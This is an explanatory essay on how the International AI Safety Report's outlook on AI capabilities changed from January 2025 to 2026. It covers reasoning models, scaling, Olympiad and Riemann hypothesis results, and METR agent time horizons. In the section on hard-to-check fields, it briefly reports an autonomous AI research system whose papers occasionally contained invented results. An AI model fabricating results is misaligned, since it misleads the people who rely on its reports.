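# How the International AI Safety Report revised its January 2025 outlook on AI capabilities

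## What the January 2025 Report said about future capabilities

The International AI Safety Report is a series of reviews of research on general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task, such as writing text, generating images and programming. The series began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where thirty nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI. The United Kingdom, as host, commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal to lead the work, according to the government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

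Bengio chairs a team of independent researchers. A panel nominated by governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD comments on drafts, as do companies that build AI, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers decide the final content. They synthesise existing research, say where experts agree and disagree, and recommend no policy. Some of the studies they use have not been peer reviewed, which is hard to avoid in a field that moves this quickly.

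Three documents matter for the outlook on capabilities. The first full edition, the January 2025 Report, came out on 29 January 2025. For it, Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, drew with 96 contributing experts on evidence published before 5 December 2024. The First Key Update followed on 15 October 2025, because a yearly publication could not keep pace with the field. In that short supplement Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *First Key Update*, covered new capabilities and the risks they affect most. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, dealt in November 2025 with safeguards and risk management, not capabilities. The second full edition, the 2026 Report, appeared on 3 February 2026, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, used evidence published before December 2025. The two full editions therefore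 view the field about a year apart. (Thirty countries nominated panel members for the first and 29 for the second; the missing one is the United States.)

### How developers make a model more capable

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers train the model by showing it examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

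Training starts with pre-training, usually the stage that needs the most compute. A language model processes trillions of words and learns to predict the next one, which occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training, which the January 2025 Report mostly called "fine-tuning", then strengthens particular abilities. Developers set the model tasks, mark its good and bad responses, and adjust the weights to favour the approaches that worked. The Report cited a review of 16 ways to enhance a model after pre-training. These methods generally needed less than 1% of the pre-training compute and improved capabilities about as much as five times more pre-training would have.

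Inference scaling means letting a trained model use more computation during inference, when it answers a question, without changing its weights. The model can draft several answers and pick one, or it can write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering. Reasoning models are trained to write out these steps. The leading example in late 2024 was OpenAI's o1, which scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o.

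The extra computation costs money each time someone uses the model, and the returns shrink. Two studies reviewed in the January 2025 Report found that capability rose roughly with the logarithm of inference compute. At that rate, if using ten times the compute adds ten points to a test score, gaining another ten takes a hundred times the original compute.

Such scores come from benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that researchers use to compare systems. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that people without a doctorate in the subject can't answer reliably even with internet access. GPT-4 got 33% in June 2023, slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o reached 49% in May 2024, and a preview version of o1 reached 70% that September, matching experts in each field.

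The January 2025 Report cautioned against reading too much into scores like these. Some models had trained on the benchmark's own solutions. In one study, researchers added obviously irrelevant sentences to primary-school word problems, and the accuracy of the o1 preview fell by 17.5%, which is hard to reconcile with taking its scores on far harder mathematics at face value. But models had also solved reasoning problems whose solutions were not in their training data, so memorisation can't fully explain their performance.

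An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human oversight. In 2024 developers typically built agents by wrapping a model in extra software, called "scaffolding", that let it plan, run code and act on the results. The best agents that year completed nearly 40% of 77 tasks, which ranged from exploiting simple website flaws to training machine learning models. Humans limited to 30 minutes per task did about as well.

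### An outlook from slow to extremely rapid

The January 2025 Report's central finding on future capabilities was that they could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years. It said that both expert opinion and the available evidence supported each of these possibilities. This forecast excludes very little, and the Report gave no probabilities to narrow it. The Report's reasoning is more useful, and distinguishes the resources companies were putting into AI from the results they could expect.

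The January 2025 Report described fast and fairly steady growth in the inputs to AI training. Compute for training the leading models was rising about fourfold a year, and the size of training datasets about 2.5-fold. (Elsewhere, the same chapter puts data growth at tenfold every three years, or about 2.2-fold a year.) Better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. Together, the compute and algorithm figures imply that effective training compute was growing roughly twelvefold a year, although the Report marked the algorithmic estimate as the less certain of the two.

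Most of this growth came from spending. Each year a dollar bought only about 1.35 times as much computation, so the remaining, nearly threefold annual increase came chiefly from companies buying more chips. The trend therefore depended on investment as much as on engineering. The January 2025 Report judged that it could probably continue until about 2030, reaching 100 times 2023 levels by the end of 2026 and 10,000 times by 2030, unless data, chips, capital or electricity ran short.

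The effect of these inputs on capabilities was harder to predict. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regularities that link the compute and data used in training to how well a model predicts the next word. These had held across increases in compute of a millionfold or more. But they are patterns in past measurements and may not hold beyond the range tested, and next-word prediction is only a proxy for useful work. Specific abilities, such as adding large numbers correctly, had sometimes appeared suddenly at a certain scale, and nobody could reliably predict which would appear next.

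Experts disagreed about whether more scaling would fix AI's remaining failures. The January 2025 Report singled out two of them, unreliability at acting in the physical world and at carrying out long tasks on a computer. According to most experts, AI in late 2024 could not use a robot to do housework, consistently avoid false statements, or independently complete a programming or research project lasting several days.

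Those who expected scaling to work pointed out that GPT-1, an early language model, could rarely produce a coherent paragraph, and that larger models had overcome this problem and many others. Sceptics answered that the remaining faults were of a different kind. They argued that deep learning, the method behind all these models, relies at least partly on memorised patterns and lacks common sense, a grasp of cause and effect, and an understanding of the physical world. They thought that more compute wouldn't fix these faults and that the new ideas needed might be years away.

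Neither argument settles the matter. Current models' failures are weak evidence of a permanent limit, because some failures of earlier models had disappeared with scale. Smooth improvement in next-word prediction also doesn't show whether an agent will be able to stay on task for a week. The January 2025 Report described inference scaling as a possible way around the dispute, since it might overcome some limitations itself or sustain progress if larger training runs stopped producing gains.

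The January 2025 Report considered "extremely rapid" progress possible partly because AI could help to build AI. Developers already used language models to write code, select training data and give feedback to other models. In a 2024 experiment by Wijk and colleagues, AI agents beat expert engineers at open-ended AI research tasks when both had two hours or less, but the engineers won when both had eight hours or more. The Report took this result as typical of AI, which did well over short periods and poorly over long ones. Little research had examined how much AI's help would speed up progress.

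### The Chair's note on o3

The writers finalised the report's text on 5 December 2024. Before it was published in January, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3. Bengio added a note at the front under his own name, and the writers added references to it alongside their main findings on capabilities.

o3 performed significantly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest available tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On some of these tests, it outperformed many, but not all, human experts. Bengio called its result on one test of abstract reasoning a breakthrough, and admitted that he and many other experts had until recently thought this out of reach.

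From this he concluded that the pace of progress "may remain high or even accelerate". He based this as much on o3's method as on its scores. The o3 results suggested that inference scaling could help to overcome earlier limitations, which would give developers a second way to improve their models besides larger training runs. Inference scaling was expensive, but he cited R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January 2025, as evidence that researchers were succeeding in making it cheaper. He also thought the results made it more urgent to understand how developers' own use of AI might affect the speed of AI development.

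In his note on o3, the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, cautioned that the evidence was limited. OpenAI had not released the model, and there was no public information about what it could do outside tests, particularly on open-ended tasks. There was also no evidence about its effects in the world, or anything to confirm or rule out major new risks. The note therefore shifts the January outlook towards faster progress, but mostly because of results on problems whose answers can be checked. It barely changes the argument about long, loosely defined work.

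### Four open questions

The January 2025 Report left open questions about scaling, reasoning models, agents and the pace of progress. It set no tests for settling these four questions, but its evidence implies what kind of finding would have supported each possible answer.

The uncertainty about scaling was whether more compute and data, used with existing methods, would remove the remaining failures. Companies could afford larger training runs, but those alone would have proved little about this. Stronger evidence would have been a model with much more pre-training, but otherwise similar methods, completing long computer tasks that its predecessor had failed. If a much larger model had predicted words better but still failed at the same tasks, that would have supported the sceptics. The comparison is hard to make in practice because developers tend to change several things at once.

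It was unclear whether the gains in reasoning models would carry over to fields such as medical research, where checking an answer can take months or years of experiments. Training on a model's own output worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, and o1 had learned largely from its own chains of thought. Improvement in fields where answers are hard to check, at a price people would pay, would have been evidence that the gains carried over. Evidence against this would have been gains that stayed within checkable problems, vanished when someone reworded the questions, or needed ever more computation for each small step.

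Even a small error rate can make an agent unreliable on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. Two studies cited in the January 2025 Report found that errors on reasoning problems rose faster with the number of steps than a constant error rate per step would predict. Evidence that agents were reliable would therefore have to show high success rates on tasks that take a skilled person many hours or days, preferably in ordinary workplaces. If scores improved on short tasks but still collapsed on long ones, that would have suggested agents were still unreliable.

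Pace is the hardest of the four to test, because the January 2025 Report gave no rates for "slow", "rapid" or "extremely rapid" progress. It also noted that there was no comprehensive, consistently up-to-date index of AI capabilities. A slowdown would have shown up as smaller gains on a fixed measure despite growing inputs, or as a shortage of data, chips, money or power that stopped the inputs from growing. Steady gains at the recent rate would have fitted "rapid". Shrinking intervals between comparable advances would have been evidence for "extremely rapid", especially if researchers could trace the change to AI doing a real share of AI development.

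## Why capabilities improved: reasoning models and larger training runs

When the January 2025 Report came out, reasoning models were new and there were only a few of them. By that autumn, the leading models were typically reasoning models, and both later documents attributed much of the year's improvement in mathematics, programming and science to the reasoning method. Larger training runs also contributed, though less directly than in earlier years.

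### How developers make and use a reasoning model

A reasoning model begins as an ordinary pre-trained language model. Its developer then gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as solving an equation with a known solution or writing code that must pass certain tests. For each problem, the model writes out a chain of thought and an answer. The program checks the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the kinds of steps that led to correct answers become more likely. The 2026 Report calls this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

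Older reinforcement learning relied mainly on people's ratings and taught models to follow instructions and hold a conversation. In the newer method, a program checks the answers, so a wrong answer gets no reward even if it is fluent. It also does not need a larger new dataset, because the model produces its own training text. Recent models learned from millions of their own chains of thought.

The 2026 Report uses a riddle to illustrate the difference a chain of thought makes. The riddle describes something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and made up a justification for every line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose coffee beans. Its answer was right, but its chain of thought was muddled. One sentence states that the pencil and the candle "seem to fit well"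 but gives a reason why they don't. The First Key Update cites studies in which models settled on a wrong answer early or reached a correct one through flawed logic. Rewarding only the final answer would do little to prevent this.

Models can answer more accurately when they use more computation per question. A graph in the 2026 Report, taken from Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), shows this for a single model called s1. As s1 uses more computation to answer, its accuracy rises substantially on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA Diamond, the doctoral-level science test. Because the model is the same throughout, a larger training run can't explain the rise. But the graph is weak evidence that more computation would improve a legal opinion or a research plan, since it covers only one model on two tests with definite answers.

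Other developers can cheaply copy some of these abilities through "distillation", which means training a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can't directly improve the best models, because it needs a stronger model to learn from.

### Where the gains of 2025 came from

The First Key Update attributed the year's advances primarily to new training techniques and extra computation at the time of use, "rather than simply training larger models". It also noted that the four largest training runs so far had all produced models published in 2025. The 2026 Report likewise said that gains came increasingly from work done after pre-training, and that more compute for pre-training continued to help.

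The two statements are consistent because the largest models were mostly not the best ones. The research organisation Epoch AI pointed out in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Compute for the very largest models grew about fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold over the same period. Some of these very large models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller rivals.

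Developers shifted their effort from pre-training to post-training because of cost. Until late 2024, they typically spent about a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Epoch AI estimated that the new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. For example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million and $2 million. Epoch AI called the tenfold figure rough because it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks, but even a much smaller saving would have been attractive. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, in this case GPT-4.5.

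These savings apply only to the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, much of it on experiments. So the shift to post-training did not make computing power less important.

Companies also lacked the chips for the next big step. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, that OpenAI had around 500,000 of the specialised chips at the start of 2025. A pre-training run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's generation would have tied up about half of them for three months, when OpenAI needed them to serve customers and run experiments. (Transformer relied heavily on Epoch AI, so the two accounts are not independent.)

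According to one estimate cited by Epoch AI, developers were increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. Starting from a hundredth of the pre-training budget, reasoning training would match that budget in eight months at this rate, and each further increase would then require as much compute as a larger pre-training run. Some of the progress of 2025 therefore came from scaling up reasoning training while it still used relatively little compute, which developers could do only once.

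### What happened to GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a test of scaling pre-training alone. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest model yet, with about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4 but without the reasoning training that o1 had received. According to the 2026 Report, the model improved as the scaling laws predicted, but OpenAI discontinued it, which suggested that more scaling may not bring proportionate economic value.

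A rough outside check supports the technical half of this. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a line relating pre-training compute to benchmark scores for eight Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months, then extended it to GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the line. Because the comparison uses one company's trend to judge another company's model, it can only show that nothing had gone badly wrong.

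"Discontinued" is too strong. TechCrunch's *OpenAI plans to phase out GPT-4.5, its largest-ever AI model* describes a narrower decision. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API, the service through which other companies build on its models, in July 2025, but kept it in ChatGPT for paying customers. OpenAI said the newer GPT-4.1 was as good or better in key areas and much cheaper. You also believed that OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

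Pre-training still improved models about as much as the scaling laws predicted, but OpenAI had found cheaper ways to make a useful product. The case is therefore mainly evidence about cost. It is weaker evidence on the January dispute over whether scaling would remove particular failures, such as losing track of a long task.

### Gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for secondary-school students. Each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, which about 8% of contestants receive. Contestants write full proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Both systems kept to the time limit, read the problems in ordinary language and used no outside tools.

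Olympiad coordinators marked Google's answers by the same criteria as the students', while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs. Luong and Lockhart (2025) acknowledged in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the coordinators did not examine the system that had produced Google's answers. The mathematician Terence Tao warned at the time that such results depend heavily on conditions, such as how many attempts a team makes before choosing one to submit, and that nobody had fixed those conditions in advance.

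The First Key Update calls the winning systems "general-purpose", while the 2026 Report describes them as "specialised for mathematical problem-solving". The developers' statements are closer to the first description, with some qualifications for Google. Its system was a version of Gemini in Deep Think mode, which explores several solutions in parallel and combines them. Luong and Lockhart said their team had given this version extra training on theorem-proving data, access to a collection of good solutions, and general hints on approaching Olympiad problems. But The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* reports that Vinay Ramasesh, a DeepMind researcher, later said Deep Think reached the same score without the Olympiad material or instructions.

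OpenAI researchers said that theirs was a general reasoning model with no Olympiad-specific preparation, though the team had collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data. Both models seem to have been general-purpose, with extra work on mathematics. Google's 2024 entry, which scored 28 points, was more specialised. Experts had to translate the problems into a formal language for it, and the computation took two to three days.

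The label matters because a program built for Olympiad problems would reveal little about AI in medicine or law. If a general training method produced the same result, similar training might also improve work in other fields. The evidence that the method was general comes largely from the companies, and OpenAI disclosed nothing about its model's design, data or computing costs. Most customers also had models that performed well below the gold-medal level. The Decoder gives a score of 31.5% for the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same problems.

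### Higher scores and the dispute over reasoning

Scores also rose on other difficult tests. The table shows earlier results alongside results up to late 2025 from the First Key Update and the 2026 Report.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 33% in June 2023; 70% in September 2024 | over 80% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in over 100 subjects) | under 5% for models from early 2024 | about 26% in August |
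| FrontierMath (unpublished mathematics problems) | under 2% on its release in 2024 | about 25% for GPT-5; about 20% for o4-mini |

About a quarter of the FrontierMath problems are at Olympiad level, half require graduate knowledge, and the remaining quarter are research questions that can take leading mathematicians days. The new models had some success even on the hardest group, so GPT-5's 25% score did not come only from the easiest. Humanity's Last Exam is a less reliable measure. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong, so a model would probably have to give wrong answers to get a perfect score in those subjects.

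Critics doubted that such scores reflected reasoning. The First Key Update cites Shojaee and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models could not solve problems above a certain complexity, even with enough computation available. This threshold shows where the tested models' ability ended in 2025. It doesn't by itself establish one interpretation of the finding, that the models succeed by sophisticated pattern-matching, because people have such limits too. Failure on new problems of a difficulty that the models normally handle would be better evidence of pattern-matching. The Olympiad's problems are new each year, and the two systems solved five out of six.

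The First Key Update also says that reasoning models' scores can drop by as much as 65% when questions are rephrased. It cites *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., October 2024). OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only a month earlier, so the paper can't have tested the 2025 models whose abilities were in dispute. The January 2025 Report gave a much smaller drop for o1-preview, and the 65% figure should not count against later models without a new test.

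According to the 2026 Report, most developers still neither track nor disclose whether test questions have leaked into their training data. Leakage is a good reason to distrust old public benchmarks, and FrontierMath kept its problems unpublished to prevent it. But leakage is a poor explanation of the Olympiad result. The graded proofs also partly answer the complaint about flawed logic, because the markers read the whole argument.

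These improvements do not help with failures outside mathematics. In 2025 leading models still did much worse than people at simple spatial tasks, such as recognising the same object from a different angle. The First Key Update uses "reasoning" to mean only the observable change, which is that models produce longer intermediate steps and better answers. It leaves open whether this is reasoning in a deeper sense. That question matters less for forecasting than how far the improvement extends to unfamiliar problems.

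### Novel insight and the Riemann hypothesis

According to the 2026 Report, most experts agreed that AI could not solve mathematics and science problems that need "novel insight". This was a reasonable reading of the evidence from 2025. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, which Google commissioned, found that the public version of Deep Think was a helpful research assistant with limited creativity.

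For mathematics, the judgement was out of date within a year. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution. The same day Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given point can stray from a standard estimate.

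The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Such a program can still prove the wrong thing if someone states the theorem incorrectly. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) therefore compared Alpöge's theorem with the version experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and found that they matched. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Andrew Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

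It is harder to establish how much of the insight came from Claude. Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude produced a new result while trying and failing to prove the hypothesis. Alpöge steered the successful attempt. He had Claude start with an easier version of the problem, then moved to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas, and he credited the model with a crucial late suggestion, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The proof was joint work, but a decisive idea from a model on a problem that had resisted mathematicians for 167 years is hard to reconcile with a general inability to produce novel insight.

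People do not yet have a proof they can read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to write one passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The checks establish that the hypothesis is true, but they don't give mathematicians the understanding that a good proof usually brings.

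### Fields where answers are hard to check

Mathematics has an advantage over most subjects because Lean can check exactly whether each step of a proof is correct, as often as a model needs. No comparable program exists for checking a business strategy or a theory of what causes a disease. The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence of what AI can do with a reliable checker, but much weaker evidence of what it can do without one.

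The Olympiad result is more relevant here because the systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that his team had developed techniques for tasks whose results are hard to verify, and that an Olympiad proof can run to several pages and take an expert hours to grade. If the techniques work as he described, reinforcement learning no longer depends entirely on answers that a simple program can check. But experts still agree on whether an Olympiad proof is correct, while they often disagree about a legal argument or a research proposal.

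Evidence from the sciences in 2025 was mixed. AI systems working under human direction designed new proteins for medical use, and laboratory tests later validated them. AI did worse when it worked more independently. The First Key Update describes an evaluation of an autonomous research system whose papers had shallow literature reviews, many failed experiments and, occasionally, invented results. In another study, AI-generated research ideas scored lower on quality than human ideas that had led to publications.

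Training on a model's own output is also riskier in these fields. If that output isn't checked, errors can enter the training data and build up over successive generations of models, which researchers call "model collapse". One possible remedy is to train a separate model to judge the answers, which could work wherever judging an answer is easier than producing it. The 2026 Report described this approach as largely theoretical.

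## AI agents and the growth of agentic coding

Software is harder to check than mathematics but easier than subjects where answers can't be checked quickly. Tests can show that a program gives the right output, but not that the code will be easy to maintain or that it does what the customer wanted. In 2025, AI agents improved quickly at the aspects of coding that tests can check, but their results in realistic workplaces were much weaker.

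### How an agent works

An agent's scaffolding runs its model in a loop. It first gives the model a goal in plain language and a list of tools, such as a file editor and a command line. The model writes a short plan and requests an action. The scaffolding carries out the action and adds the result, such as an error message, to the text that the model reads next. The model then requests another action, and so on until it submits its work or reaches a limit on time or computation. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, many agents also have a memory, where they store notes to look up later in the task.

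A coding agent can run its own code, read any error and try again. In 2025, agents still did not reliably recover from their mistakes. According to the 2026 Report, they often lost track of their progress as tasks grew longer, and a pop-up advertisement on a website could derail a task.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring agents by how long a skilled person needs to do the tasks the agents can complete (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). The main figures on agents in both later documents come from this measure.

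The original set had about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between two seconds and eight hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the researchers timed the tasks by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to work as fast as they could, and then taking the geometric mean of the successful times. Where the researchers had no reliable human time, they used an estimate. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and a program scored the attempts.

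For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives a chance of 80%.

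A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The odds of success also vary between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. When METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people who set the times were new to each task, so two hours is closer to what a freelancer or new employee would need than to what someone familiar with the project would.

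### Why the two documents give different figures

The First Key Update reports that the best 50% horizon, the length of tasks an AI agent can complete with 50% success, rose from 18 minutes to over 2 hours in a year. The 2026 Report leads with 80% horizons instead, which rose from under 10 minutes to about half an hour. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, noted that METR measured GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, which explains most of the apparent conflict. The 2026 Report gives nearly the same two figures elsewhere.

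A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. If GPT-5 had failed at a constant rate for each minute of a task, its 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. The actual figure is lower, partly because the model fails some short tasks every time. Many jobs would need something like 99% reliability. Extending GPT-5's fitted curve to that rate gives a horizon of only about 30 seconds, though this estimate is rough because METR doesn't report 99% horizons and has too few suitable short tasks to measure them well.

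The two documents also imply different rates of growth. A rise from 18 minutes to 2 hours in a year is 2.7 doublings, or one about every 4.4 months, and using 2 hours 17 minutes shortens that to 4.1 months. But the 2026 Report extends a trend of one doubling every seven months, which Kwa and colleagues had found for the period since 2019, while noting that it might have sped up since 2024. The 80% figures fit the slower rate better, because a rise from 10 minutes to 30 in a year means doubling every 7.6 months, or somewhat faster if the starting point was well under 10.

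According to the 2026 Report, if the seven-month trend continues, agents could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The table shows calculations for this trend and for the faster rate, both starting from an 80% horizon of 30 minutes at the end of November 2025.

| Doubling time | Late 2025 | End of 2027 | January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 30 minutes | about 6 hours | about 70 hours |
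| 4.4 months | 30 minutes | about 26 hours | about 1,300 hours |

Seventy hours is nearly nine working days, and 1,300 hours is about eight months of full-time work. The faster row assumes that the 80% horizon will grow as quickly as the 50% horizon did, but the two don't always grow at the same rate. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

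Early results from 2026 nevertheless favoured the faster rate. An online encyclopedia's table of METR results lists an 80% horizon of 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. METR had changed its tasks by then, and Opus 4.5 scored 42 minutes on the new set. At seven months per doubling, that increase would have taken about five months. Anthropic's models made it in two and a half, although two consecutive models are weak evidence of a trend.

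Equal multiples of human time may also not be equal increases in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose again for longer tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 80% horizon's growth in 2025 was largely within that 2-to-30-minute range, which is a reason for caution about extrapolating the trend.

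### SWE-bench Verified and the quality of code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source software projects. An agent receives a project's code and a description of a bug, and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. The best models solved almost none of these problems at the start of 2024, about 40% late that year and over 60% by mid-2025, according to the First Key Update.

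Some of this improvement may reflect memorization. The problems are public, and the First Key Update cites an analysis in which models' output overlapped word for word with up to 35% of the benchmark's text, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark designed to limit memorization, the best reasoning model solved 53% of medium problems and none of the hard ones without outside tools. But its problems are contest-style puzzles, so the lower scores don't measure how much memorization inflated SWE-bench scores.

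Software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or broke project conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). If that proportion held for a model scoring 60%, maintainers would accept its code for only about 30% of the problems. Other studies in the First Key Update found that AI-written code ran at least three times slower than human solutions, used far more memory, or was harder to maintain. SWE-bench Verified still shows how fast agents improved from almost nothing, but it is a poor measure of how much finished work they can do.

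### What coding tools do for developers

Even so, 51% of professional developers reported using AI tools every day in a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. But 47% somewhat or highly mistrusted the tools, and most did not use the more autonomous agents. The survey therefore mainly shows wide use of AI assistance, which can mean just completing a line of code, rather than wide delegation of whole tasks.

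The First Key Update reports two conflicting findings on productivity. In large experiments at major companies, developers with AI code completion finished 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained most. In a controlled study of 16 experienced developers, those using AI took 19% longer. If working hours stayed the same, the first result amounts to about 21% less time per task.

The two studies tested different situations. The 16 developers worked on large, complex codebases that they knew well, so writing a change themselves could be quicker than explaining it to a model and checking the answer. The 2026 Report notes that they believed AI was speeding them up, which makes developers' own estimates of their gains hard to trust. With so few participants, the study can't show that AI slows experts in general. The company experiments covered far more people, but counting completed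 tasks can miss the extra work that hard-to-maintain code causes later.

METR tried another design in November 2026. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, both from Anthropic. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

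A fixed task makes models easier to compare, because participants can't choose different work when they have a better tool. But both groups had AI, so the pilot doesn't show how either would have compared with people working without it. Running time is also easy to measure, so the 1.8-fold gain may not carry over to work with a less obvious target.

### Lower success in simulated workplaces

In 2025, agents did much worse on work that resembled an ordinary office job. The First Key Update cites a customer-service simulation in which the best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks. Domain experts judged the simulation realistic in 90% of cases. In a simulated small software firm, the best agents completed 30% of 175 tasks, such as gathering information and writing emails. The best model succeeded only 12% of the time on open-ended web tasks, such as planning a trip or making a purchase.

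The 2026 Report calls the difference between test results and practical usefulness an "evaluation gap". These percentages can't measure the size of that gap, because the simulations and the coding benchmarks used different tasks and sometimes different models. The customer-service study, for instance, appeared in conference proceedings in spring 2025, before GPT-5 came out. But several features of office work would plausibly make it harder for an agent. A colleague may leave out important information, goals can change halfway through, and there is no automatic test for whether an email is good. Agents in 2025 also could not build up knowledge of an organisation as an employee does.

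METR designed its tasks to avoid most of these difficulties, so that people and agents get the same clear instructions. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when researchers judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. A long time horizon is therefore good evidence that an agent can do well-specified software work, but much weaker evidence that it can do a software engineer's job.

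### Multi-day projects in late 2026

According to the 2026 Report, most experts agreed that general-purpose AI could not independently execute projects lasting several days. The best 50% horizon was then about five hours. On 14 January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, made a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March, she thought this was much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she pointed to Opus 4.6, which had already reached about 12 hours.

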